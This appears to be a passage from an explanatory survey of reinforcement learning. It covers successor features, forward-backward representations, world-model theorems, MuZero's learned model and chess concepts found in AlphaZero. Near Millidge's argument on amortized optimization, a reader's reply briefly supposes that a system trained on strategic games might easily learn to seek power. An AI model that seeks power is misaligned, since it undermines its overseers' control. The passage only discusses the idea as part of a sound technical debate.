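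$$r(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+w_d\phi_d(s)$$

The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, but later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, it can expect

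$$Q_r^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t)\Big]=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi_i(s_t)\Big]=\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^\pi(s,a)$$

The middle step substitutes the weighted sum for $r$ and reorders the terms. So if reward is a weighted sum of features, long-run value is a weighted sum of the successor features $\psi_i$, with the same weights. Each $\psi_i$ is the discounted amount of feature $i$ that the agent can expect to encounter. It depends on the environment and the policy, but not on the reward.

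Suppose a cyclist can take a coast road, with successor features of 4 for sunshine and 1 for hills, or a moor road, with 2 and 3. If she gives sunshine a weight of 1 and hills a weight of 0, the coast is worth 4 and the moor 2. If she then changes the weights to −1 for sunshine and 2 for hills, she can calculate that the coast is worth −2 and the moor 4 without riding either road again.

This only compares policies the agent already has. One way to get good behaviour for new weights is to store several policies and, at each step, take the action that looks best under any of them. Another is to train one network on many random sets of weights $w$, so that it has a policy $\pi_w$ for each. The agent then only needs to find the right $w$ for the reward it receives. If no weights reproduce the reward exactly, it usually uses the least-squares fit, which minimizes the average squared difference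 between the true reward and the weighted sum.

### Forward-backward representations

Designers who use ordinary successor features need a way to choose the features $\phi$. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) proposes learning them from how the environment works. For an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a given policy, a table could list how often it will visit each state $s'$, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each entry by the reward at $s'$ and adding up the results gives the policy's value for any reward.

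The table is huge, and every policy has its own. A forward-backward representation therefore approximates each entry with two lists of $d$ numbers:

$$m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')$$

Here $m$ is the number of visits relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data. $F$ summarizes where the agent is heading, and $B$ summarizes the ways of reaching $s'$. To turn a reward into a task vector $z$, the agent goes through the states in its data, multiplies each one's $B$ by its reward, and takes the average:

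$$z=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s')\,B(s')\big]$$

The value of an action is the average of $m$ times the reward, which simplifies to $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. The policy $\pi_z$ picks the action with the highest value.

If the two lists reproduced the tables perfectly, the agent would have an optimal policy for every possible reward. But *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that this requires $d$ to be at least the number of combinations of states and actions. For a robot whose joints can be at any angle, that number is infinite. With any smaller $d$, the agent's estimate of the best achievable value is off by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards.

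A task vector $z$ with fewer entries than there are states must lose some information about the reward. A reward on 104 states consists of 104 independent numbers. If $z$ has only 50 entries, a 54-dimensional family of rewards gives $z=0$, the same as no reward. Multiplying one of these rewards by a million still gives $z=0$, so the agent can't detect it however large it is.

### How bad can the result be?

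Suppose the agent uses a fitted reward $\hat r$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward $r$ in every state. The discount weights add up to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, so any policy's values under the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best for the fitted one. Writing $V$ for a policy's value,

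$$V_r(\pi^*)\;\le\;V_{\hat r}(\pi^*)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;V_r(\hat\pi)+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The first and last steps switch between the two rewards, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. So an agent that acts optimally for $\hat r$ loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Di Ventura and colleagues prove this as part of a larger bound, which also includes a term for errors in the learned successor features.

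A fit that is slightly wrong everywhere is fairly harmless. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an error of at most 0.05, the loss is at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent can collect at most 10, so the loss is at most a tenth of the maximum. With $\gamma=0.99$, the loss could be 10, but the maximum is 100, so the fraction is the same.

But $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any state, while least squares minimizes the average squared error. A fit can be nearly perfect across a million states and still have a large error in the one state that matters for the goal, in which case the bound guarantees very little.

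### Four places

Suppose an agent picks one of four places, A1, A2, B1 or B2, and collects the reward there once. Its features record only the letter.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Least-squares fit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Least-squares fit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fit has to give both A places the same number, so it gives them the average of their rewards. With the first reward, the agent goes to B and gets 0.6 instead of 1. The largest error is 0.5 and only one step counts, so the bound allows a loss of up to 1, while the actual loss is 0.4.

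A forward-backward representation that records only the letter gives the same result. Let $B$ be $(\sqrt2,0)$ for the A places and $(0,\sqrt2)$ for the B places, and let all four places be equally common in the data. The first reward then becomes the task vector $z=(0.354,\,0.424)$. Its dot product with $B$ is 0.5 for the A places and 0.6 for the B places.

With the second reward, the fit is zero everywhere, so the agent is indifferent between all four places. Going to A2 is optimal according to the fit, but it yields −1 when the agent could have had 1. That loss of 2 is the most the bound allows, so no general guarantee could be stronger.

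One more feature solves both problems if it is $+1$ at A1, $-1$ at A2 and 0 at B1 and B2. The first reward is then 0.5 for the letter A, plus 0.6 for the letter B, plus 0.5 times the new feature, which gives 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.6 at A1, A2, B1 and B2. The second reward is the new feature itself. The agent would still need a fourth feature to represent a preference for B1 over B2.

This may be a limit on the agent's competence, or only on which goals it can be given. If the agent can't distinguish A1 from A2, going to B is the sensible choice, since a random A place gives an average reward of only 0.5. But in most of these systems, the features restrict only the rewards that the agent can represent, while its policy also receives the full state. The agent might then be able to walk to A1 and still have no task vector that means "go to A1". An engineer could fix that without adding a feature to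 the network. However, an agent that has practised only with rewards about letters may never have learned to head for one particular A place.

### Good features, bad fit

An agent can also fail when its features are good enough. Suppose its only feature is $+1$ at the best place, which pays 1, and $-1$ at three others, which pay 0.6 each. The least-squares weight is

$$w=\frac{1\times1-3\times0.6}{4}=-0.2$$

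The fitted reward is −0.2 at the best place and 0.2 at the others, so the agent avoids the best place. Any positive weight would have sent it there. The three mediocre places outweighed the good one because least squares minimizes the average squared error, while the agent only needs to know which place is best.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, study this problem in simulated robots. They prove that the loss is at most the largest error in the fitted reward multiplied by a measure of how much the resulting policy and the best policy differ in how often they visit each state. So an agent loses nothing if it visits each state as often as the best policy does, even if the fitted reward is wrong. Their method, BLS, starts from the least-squares task vector and adjusts it to raise the fitted reward of high-reward states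 above that of other states, without moving too far from the original fit.

Across five ways of learning features, BLS raised the average success rate on nine navigation and manipulation tasks from 28.7% to 35.1%. The largest effect came from a test on a maze, in which they varied the number of features but kept the number of reward samples fixed:

| Number of features | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
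| 50 | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| 200 | 25.3% | 82.1% |
| 500 | 9.2% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 82.7% |

This is close to a real version of the engineer's test. For a given number of features, both columns use the same features and trained policies and differ only in the task vector. With 500 features, the agent could reach its goals about 80% of the time, but least squares usually gave it the wrong task vector, and it succeeded only 9.2% of the time. Someone who saw only that second result might have concluded that the agent lacked the concepts.

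Tu and colleagues say that the link between ranking rewards correctly and visiting the right states is an observation, not a theorem. The gains were generally smaller on tasks that give some reward in most states.

### Choosing features before anyone states a goal

When designers can use only a few features, each short task vector must stand for many different rewards. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that the best policy for each vector is the optimal policy for the average of those rewards. In the four-place example, many rewards have an average of 0.5 over the A places and 0.6 over the B places. If A1 and A2 are equally likely to be the better A place, going to B is the best single policy for all of these rewards together.

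How much is lost depends on which rewards the designers expect. The least-squares fit is the right average if the reward in each state is independent random noise. Ollivier shows how to train features directly for such rewards and for several other kinds, such as rewards that change smoothly from one state to the next or occur at a few scattered goals.

The resulting features can be surprisingly narrow. Suppose the agent can go anywhere, can use only one feature, and faces rewards drawn from a bell curve. Ollivier proves that the best feature is then zero in all but two states. The agent goes to whichever of those two states has the higher reward and ignores all the others.

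A calculation for the four places shows why this can be a good idea. If each place's reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the agent's average reward is:

| Features | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Two features, one for each letter | 0.40 |
| One feature comparing A1 with B1 | 0.56 |
| Four features, one for each place | 1.03 |

A single feature that ignores half the places works better than two features that cover all of them, because averaging A1 with A2 hides the extreme values an agent is searching for. But if the owner then asks for B2, the agent with the single feature gets a task vector of zero.

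A single feature can also identify more goals if the agent expects rewards to take a simple form. If the reward is always 1 at one place and 0 elsewhere, a feature that numbers the places from 1 to 4 is enough, because the task vector is then the number of the rewarded place. For example, a reward of 1 at the third place gives the vector "3". The agent has to know that rewards take this form, because a reward of 3 at the first place would give the same vector.

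Ollivier thinks very narrow features mostly show that the assumed rewards don't resemble the ones people care about. He suggests training on a mixture of expectations, but says it is unclear how much that would help. He adds that forward-backward features aren't necessarily the best when designers already know the range of tasks to expect. Those features are meant to preserve the long-term behaviour of the environment under many policies, which he describes as closer in spirit to a model of the world.

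### Goals that are not sums of rewards

So far, every goal has been a reward that the agent adds up over time, but some goals don't have this form. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons and its owner wants it to press them equally often. If the buttons give rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the agent presses the first with probability $p$, its average reward is $p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2$. This is highest at $p=1$ or $p=0$, unless the two rewards are equal, in which case every $p$ is equally good, so no choice of rewards makes pressing the buttons equally often the only best policy.

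*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-action example like this one to show that standard forward-backward agents may lack the policy a goal requires. The paper considers any goal that is a smooth function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Examples include exploring as evenly as possible, imitating another agent's pattern of behaviour, and collecting reward while respecting a constraint.

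Bagatella and colleagues address this by training the agent with a bonus for acting randomly. Given two buttons, the policy chooses each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the button's reward. Equal rewards give a 50–50 split, and a difference of 0.85 gives 70–30. When a goal arrives, the agent tries many task vectors, predicts the visits each would produce, and picks the one that scores best. They prove that, for any such goal, some task vector gives a policy arbitrarily close to the best one. The proof assumes perfect training, and they acknowledge that representing every random policy would require infinitely long task vectors.

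In a simple environment where the agent picks a point and stays there, the new method and the standard one both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. When the goal was to explore evenly, the new method scored 0.90 and the standard one 0.37. On the constrained task, the new method scored 0.65 and the standard one 0, although the new method's score varied a lot across only three runs. With simulated robots, the difference depended on whether the goal included actions. When a two-legged walker had to match the states that a partly random expert visits, the methods did about equally well (−5.25 for the new method and −5.35 for the standard one, where 0 is a perfect match). When it had to match the expert's actions too, the new method did far better (−1.48 against −9.40).

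This allows more kinds of goals, but doesn't add distinctions that the features lack. An agent whose features record only the letter would predict equally many visits to A1 and A2 whatever it did, so it couldn't aim to spend three quarters of its time at A1.

### What do the test scores measure?

Missing features are only one of several sources of error in published scores. Di Ventura and colleagues separated these sources in a small grid of four rooms with 104 squares, where they could calculate the exact answers. They divided the squares into blocks and used one feature per block. The error from unrepresentable rewards fell as the blocks shrank, and disappeared with one feature per square. But for agents that must generalize across task vectors, the error in the learned successor features grew with the number of features. Forward-backward agents had no separate error for unrepresentable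 rewards, but their approximation of the visit table was worse with few features. The total error was similar across the methods.

Training can also fail even when the dimension is large enough. Zheng and colleagues trained a forward-backward agent in a world with three states and three actions, and after 100,000 steps it hadn't converged to the correct representation. They attribute this to the representation and the policies depending on each other. Their simpler version learns which states a single fixed policy visits, then improves on that policy once. It converged easily and scored 24% better on average across ten groups of tasks. The score rose from 246 to 645 for a simulated four-legged robot but fell slightly, from 400 to 379, for a two-legged one.

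Scores for the same method also vary widely between research groups, so they are weak evidence of what the features can express. Zheng and colleagues reported a 2% success rate for the standard forward-backward method at moving a single cube with a robot arm, while Tu and colleagues reported 50.4% on what appears to be the same task.

In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025), trained agents often predicted a negative number of future visits to a state, which is impossible, and many of their other predictions were far too large. Making the original networks bigger didn't help, but changing the architecture and training the policy to stay close to actions in the data did. At least part of these agents' shortfall therefore comes from learning the environment badly, which would hurt them even on goals their features can express.

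### What a learning system could do differently

The bound and the four-place example assume that the features stay fixed after the reward arrives. A system that can still learn could use the errors in its fit, which the frozen agent doesn't use. With the first reward, the letter-only fit is wrong by 0.5 at A1 and by −0.5 at A2, even though the two places have identical features. Unless these errors are noise, the features leave out something relevant to the reward. If the agent's sensors record the number as well as the letter, retraining to reduce the errors could add the missing feature.

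Zero-shot agents are also usually given a dataset of states already labelled with rewards, according to *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026). Bagot instead has the agent try one of its existing policies, observe the reward, and use the result to choose the next policy. The agent can discover the goal this way, but it still searches among behaviours it learned earlier. Ollivier notes that the zero-shot framework does not account for uncertainty about the reward, and that other methods probably work better in such cases.

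The environment usually has to stay the same too. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents of this type in a grid world, where they adapted to new rewards in a fixed environment but failed when the environment varied. Agents trained to adapt over several attempts improved with more varied training, but they needed many different training rewards to generalize. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) adds that most successes assume large, varied datasets and sensors that reveal the full state of the world.

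Letting the parameters change doesn't guarantee better features. Jeen took agents that had trained on a small, poor dataset and continued their training on a better one. After 250,000 steps, they did no better than agents that had started from scratch. When he let agents continue learning by acting in the environment, none of the methods consistently improved on its starting performance. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach had more success using their simplified agent as a starting point for further training. But these experiments measured scores, which can rise because an agent makes better use of its old features without learning new ones.

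## Does skill at many goals require a fuller model of the world?

An agent that pursues a single goal can ignore whatever doesn't affect that goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that does reasonably well at a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have a model of the world, in the sense that its choices contain enough information to predict what its actions do. This holds whatever the agent's design or training, even if it was trained only to learn a good response to each combination of goal and situation.

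### The theorem

Suppose a world has a finite number of states, and taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $p$. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate $\hat p$ of each of these probabilities.

A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, such as taking a certain action now, being in a certain state at the next step, or reaching a state eventually. The length of the list is the goal's depth $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

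The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate is at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best agent would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this one must manage 72%. The theorem is that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of every $p$ with an error of at most

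$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p=0.3$, this gives:

| Goal depth | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that often fails can still need an accurate model if its goals are long enough. If it succeeds at goals of depth 201 only a tenth as often as an optimal agent would, its model must be at least as accurate as the bound requires of an optimal agent at depth 21.

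Rare events are an exception. If $p$ is 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. For one such goal, the agent raises either a left or a right flag, then presses the lever ten times. It succeeds if it raised the left flag and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it raised the right flag and the door opens more than $k$ times. It has to choose the flag with its first action.

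With $k=2$, the left alternative has a 38% chance of success, so a perfect agent raises the right-hand flag. With $k=3$, the left alternative has a 65% chance, so the agent switches. An observer can infer from the switch that three openings out of ten is the typical result, so $p$ is near 0.3. An imperfect agent could switch at the wrong point only if its failure rate were at least 0.38 in this example. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model without looking inside the agent.

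This doesn't work if the agent is good only at goals about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which lever is most likely to open the door, but not how likely. It will choose the same lever whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about any particular probability.

Tests of the method used a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and agents that had seen between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average. These agents already planned with a learned model, so the experiment tests the extraction method but doesn't show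 that other kinds of agent develop a model. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

### Whose variables describe the goals?

The theorem starts from a fixed list of states and covers only goals about those states. Suppose the states of the sorting machine's world describe only colours and positions. A machine that can reliably achieve any goal about colours and positions must have learned how its choices affect them, but the theorem doesn't show that it has learned anything about magnetism. If the states also describe magnetism, the theorem doesn't apply to the colour sorter, which fails at goals about magnetism.

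So a wide range of goals requires a wide model, but the theorem gives no reason to think that an agent can serve a goal its model omits. It suggests that the agent can't, because an agent whose choices contain no good estimate of some probability can't be reliable at the goals that test that probability.

An extension of the theorem seems at first to contradict this. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a similar result for agents that choose at random and can't see the full state. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half, since an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives could succeed half as often as the best agent and reveal nothing. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, though it's hard to see at first how an agent could be good at goals about states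 it can't tell apart.

The goals in the proof require almost no skill. They have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually press the lever ten times. Its only decision is which flag to raise, which requires knowing $p$. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that the result changes if goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the true states. If every state looks the same to the agent, it can act optimally without knowing how the world works. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent could learn $p$ in such a world. Presumably someone who can see the true states would have to score its attempts.

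Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that has to work out which of several environments it is in. Suppose one factory's supplier paints the magnets red and another's paints them blue, and the belt looks the same in both. An agent that reliably picks magnets in both factories must remember something that distinguishes them, such as which objects slid together earlier. If a wrong pick counts as a loss of 1 and the agent's average loss is at most 0.1 in either factory, their bound implies that someone reading its memory could tell which factory it was in at least 90% of the time (ignoring discounting). The agent doesn't have to remember differences between the factories that never change the best choice. Yamin and colleagues also show that predictions about the environment can be recovered from memory only as finely as the goals test them.

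### Uneven models

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that chooses actions using only the current state and the goal can't be reliable at everything. Whatever failure rate someone is willing to accept, the agent will exceed it on some sufficiently long goal, because small weaknesses multiply. If an agent is 99% as good as possible at one step and a goal repeats that step 500 times, the agent succeeds less than 1% as often as the best agent would.

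This limits how much the original theorem can guarantee. If $1-\delta$ shrinks by 1% with every extra sub-goal, the bound for $p=0.3$ never falls below about 0.11, however long the goals are.

Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's model one transition at a time. In a maze of 625 squares, they put a key and a door where the agent's model had passed their test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. Gaps in its model were inevitable because it had learned from limited experience. The test also requires someone to know the true probabilities. Still, the agent's skill at each goal clearly depended on which part of its model the goal used.

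### Training for one goal

An agent trained for a single goal has less need to learn a full model of the world. Suppose an action has a value of 1, and the possible next states are worth 0, 1 and 2. The action might always lead to the state worth 1, or it might lead to the other two with equal probability. The values alone don't distinguish these cases, and the agent doesn't need to distinguish them for this goal. It would need to if a second goal rewarded only the state worth 1, because the action always reaches that state in the first case and never in the second.

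Models that predict the same values for the relevant policies are value-equivalent, even if they disagree about everything else. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that one goal is usually enough to rule out all but the true model in a finite world without randomness. If outcomes are random, having as many goals as states is enough, provided the goals are sufficiently different.

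In practice, training an agent on a few goals can be enough to recover a world model that is useful for other goals. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on only four goals, each of which was to move a simulated robot arm to a certain position. They then searched for the world model that best explained the agent's values, and trained new policies entirely inside that model. Those policies were nearly optimal at reaching particular angular velocities, which the original agent had never received a reward for.

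This is good evidence that an agent can learn more than its goals seem to require. But an arm's velocity determines where it will be next, so velocity was already relevant to the position goals. The researchers also had to extract the model and train new policies to use it for the new goals. By the engineer's test described earlier, the agent had the features and lacked only the goal.

### What MuZero's model can't do

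MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a very high level, illustrates the gap between high scores and a good model. It converts the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how each action would change them. It uses these numbers to predict rewards, the long-run value of the position and which actions its search will favour. Training corrects only those predictions, so the numbers don't have to describe the board or screen. This is an attempt to learn a value-equivalent model.

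In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts total reward. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then ran the same sequences of actions through each agent's learned model and the real environment, and compared the total rewards.

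The model predicted one or two steps accurately, but its errors grew over longer sequences, even when predicting the results of MuZero's own behaviour. The errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues next measured how useful the model was for planning. MuZero chooses actions by searching through possible futures inside its model, using a learned policy to decide which actions to try first. They replaced this policy with one that gave every action equal weight. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the estimates couldn't compensate for the model's errors. The search worked to some extent on the pole task, but much worse than the same search using the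 game's true rules. It failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout.

So why does MuZero play so well? Its search repeatedly tries the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a)=Q(a)+c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value the search has found for action $a$ so far, $\pi(a)$ is the probability the learned policy gives it, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries. The factor $c$ is nearly constant. If there are four actions and the learned policy gives one of them a probability of 1%, that action's second term is 1/25 of what it would be if all four had equal probability. The search will rarely try it, so a bad prediction about it will rarely matter.

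The learned policy therefore steers the search toward familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. In the pole task, He and colleagues confirmed that the simulated sequences had smaller errors when the learned policy guided the search.

A new goal could remove this protection, because the best actions for it may be ones that MuZero has rarely tried. He and colleagues didn't test new goals, so this is an inference from their results. An agent trained for one goal can still learn many concepts. Researchers have found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which was trained only to win.

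### Later tests of learned models

Newer experiments mostly show that an agent can score well with a poor model, though the quality of the model depends on the task. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with an extra network that turned its internal numbers back into pictures. In Go and the board game Gomoku, the pictures stayed close to the real board for several moves and then blurred. In the Atari games, small moving objects were often blurred or missing, including the ball in Breakout, although the agent still played well. The extra network may have been bad at drawing small objects, so the missing ball doesn't prove that the model left it out. Guei and colleagues found that planning could compensate for many of the model's errors, but very large searches could make play worse.

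Some of the problem comes from the training method. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the kind of training MuZero uses doesn't always lead to the correct model or even the correct values, and proposes corrections.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found the same gap in newer agents. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could get high rewards in simple control tasks even when their models predicted badly a few steps ahead, especially if they learned from images. They then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards and values and suggest actions, and planned using only its model of how the world changes. Agents with accurate models did as well as before. Agents trained on images in the pole and pendulum tasks did much worse, so the removed parts had been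 compensating for a bad model. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and model accuracy were not significantly correlated across those tasks.

A change of goal can expose these weaknesses even when it involves no unfamiliar positions or actions. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes a model trained on Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The model did badly at Avoid-T, which requires only moving around, because some combinations of familiar positions and actions had been rare in training.

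Designers can make goals easier to change by separating them from the rest of the model. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) make the predicted reward depend only on a set of readable symbols. Their agents can adapt to a new reward without more experience, but only if it refers to the same symbols. As in the previous section, an agent's features restrict the rewards it can represent.

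### Why interchangeable goals are expensive

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two ways of choosing what to do. A direct optimizer searches for a good action each time it faces a situation. An amortized optimizer learns in advance to go straight from situations to answers, so the effort spent on learning serves many later uses.

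A robot with five possible actions at each step might have to check $5^{10}$ sequences, or nearly ten million, to look ten steps ahead. A learned policy chooses an action after one calculation, but if the owner changes the goal, it keeps choosing actions suited to the old one. The robot that searches only has to score the same sequences against the new goal.

The two approaches also have different limits. With enough computing power, a chess program that searches needs only the rules, while one that just learns from examples may need millions of games. More computing power will only help the second program fit those games better. Most systems that search use both methods, as MuZero does. Millidge thinks people do too, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important. He expects advanced AI to be mainly amortized, with some search, but is quite uncertain about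 this.

Millidge also argues that making goals fully interchangeable takes a lot of computing resources. In the ideal design, anyone can replace the reward function without changing the rest of the system, as with the sorting machine's separate line of scoring code. But the world model would have to keep information that is useless for the current goal in case it is useful for another. A model that tracks 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states, while one that tracks only the 10 facts relevant to its goal has 1,024. Planning from scratch at every step also takes a lot of computation. Designers who need only a few goals can greatly reduce these demands by letting the system specialise, so he doesn't think full interchangeability is the normal case.

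Search alone isn't enough for this kind of flexibility, since MuZero searches inside a model that its training shaped around one reward.

Critics replied that Millidge's argument doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, and he agreed that it was only about redirecting a running system. Another reader thought the argument implied that some goals are easier to instil than others. A system trained to play long strategic games might easily learn to seek power but be hard to turn into a good conversationalist, while the reverse might be true of a chatbot.

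One reader replied more directly that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include language models, are already much more flexible than Millidge's specialised agents. They can pursue roughly any goal that is plausible given their training data, including most goals people would think of. The reader expected this to be most true before developers train the model further on whether it achieves particular outcomes, though some of the flexibility would probably survive. This seems right for goals that people write about, but learning to predict text does little to teach a model distinctions that are missing from human writing.

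## Can reward alone create the concepts a goal needs?

Rich concepts can come from reward as well as from human writing. AlphaZero learned chess only from the rules and the results of its own games, so reward must have created the chess concepts that researchers found in it.

### Learning chess from wins and losses

AlphaZero's neural network receives a position as a set of 8-by-8 grids showing where each type of piece stands, plus details such as castling rights. It produces a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the result. Before each move in training, a search uses these outputs to run 800 simulations, which give it better move probabilities $\pi(a)$. After the game, training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce

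$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term is small when the network predicts the result well, and the second is smallest when its move probabilities match those of the search. A further term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

The parameters start as random numbers, so the first games are random too. The inputs already distinguish queens from pawns, but nothing in the formula makes a queen worth more. The network can learn that a queen is worth more only because the side with an extra queen tends to win.

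### Looking for chess concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network at many points during training. They defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number or a yes-or-no answer. Some rules came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written formulas for material (the pieces each side has left), king safety, threats and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116, including rules for detecting forks, pins and various pawn structures.

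They used probes, which are small models trained to read a chosen concept from a network's internal activity. For up to 100,000 positions from human games, they recorded the 16,384 numbers that each layer of the network produces. They then looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that matched the concept, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. They tested each probe on new positions and scored it by

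$$r^2=1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the probe}}{\text{variance of the concept}}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, the score was very low early in training and began to rise after 16,000 training steps. In the middle of the network, it was above 0.75 by step 64,000, meaning the probe's squared error was less than a quarter of the error from always guessing the average.

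Other concepts and habits appeared in a fairly consistent order during the million training steps:

| Training steps | What the network acquired |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The importance of material |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves |
| From about 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to matter in its evaluations |
| About 128,000 | Piece values close to those in chess books |

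Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of the network before he saw these measurements. He thought the version at step 16,000 evaluated material crudely, and that the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

The layer where probes worked best also varied by concept. Probes detected threats of checkmate with increasing accuracy in later layers, but their accuracy on Stockfish's general score for threats peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The network may use the information behind that score in an intermediate step and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

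Probes can miss concepts for the same reason. They did badly on several pawn concepts, perhaps because the penalty on their weights makes it hard to combine information about many pawns. They can also detect something that only correlates with the concept. In all 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation most overrated White's chances, White could capture Black's queen. The probe had apparently learned to detect that possible capture, even when Black could take a queen back.

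### Do networks use the concepts they have?

A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the information affects its moves. More recent studies have tested for such effects by changing the network's internal activity and observing the results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent trained by reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It found that the agent, which had no built-in model of the game, had learned concepts that it used to form plans. Researchers could steer the agent by altering those plans inside the network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) described how the parts of such a network represent a path and extend it.

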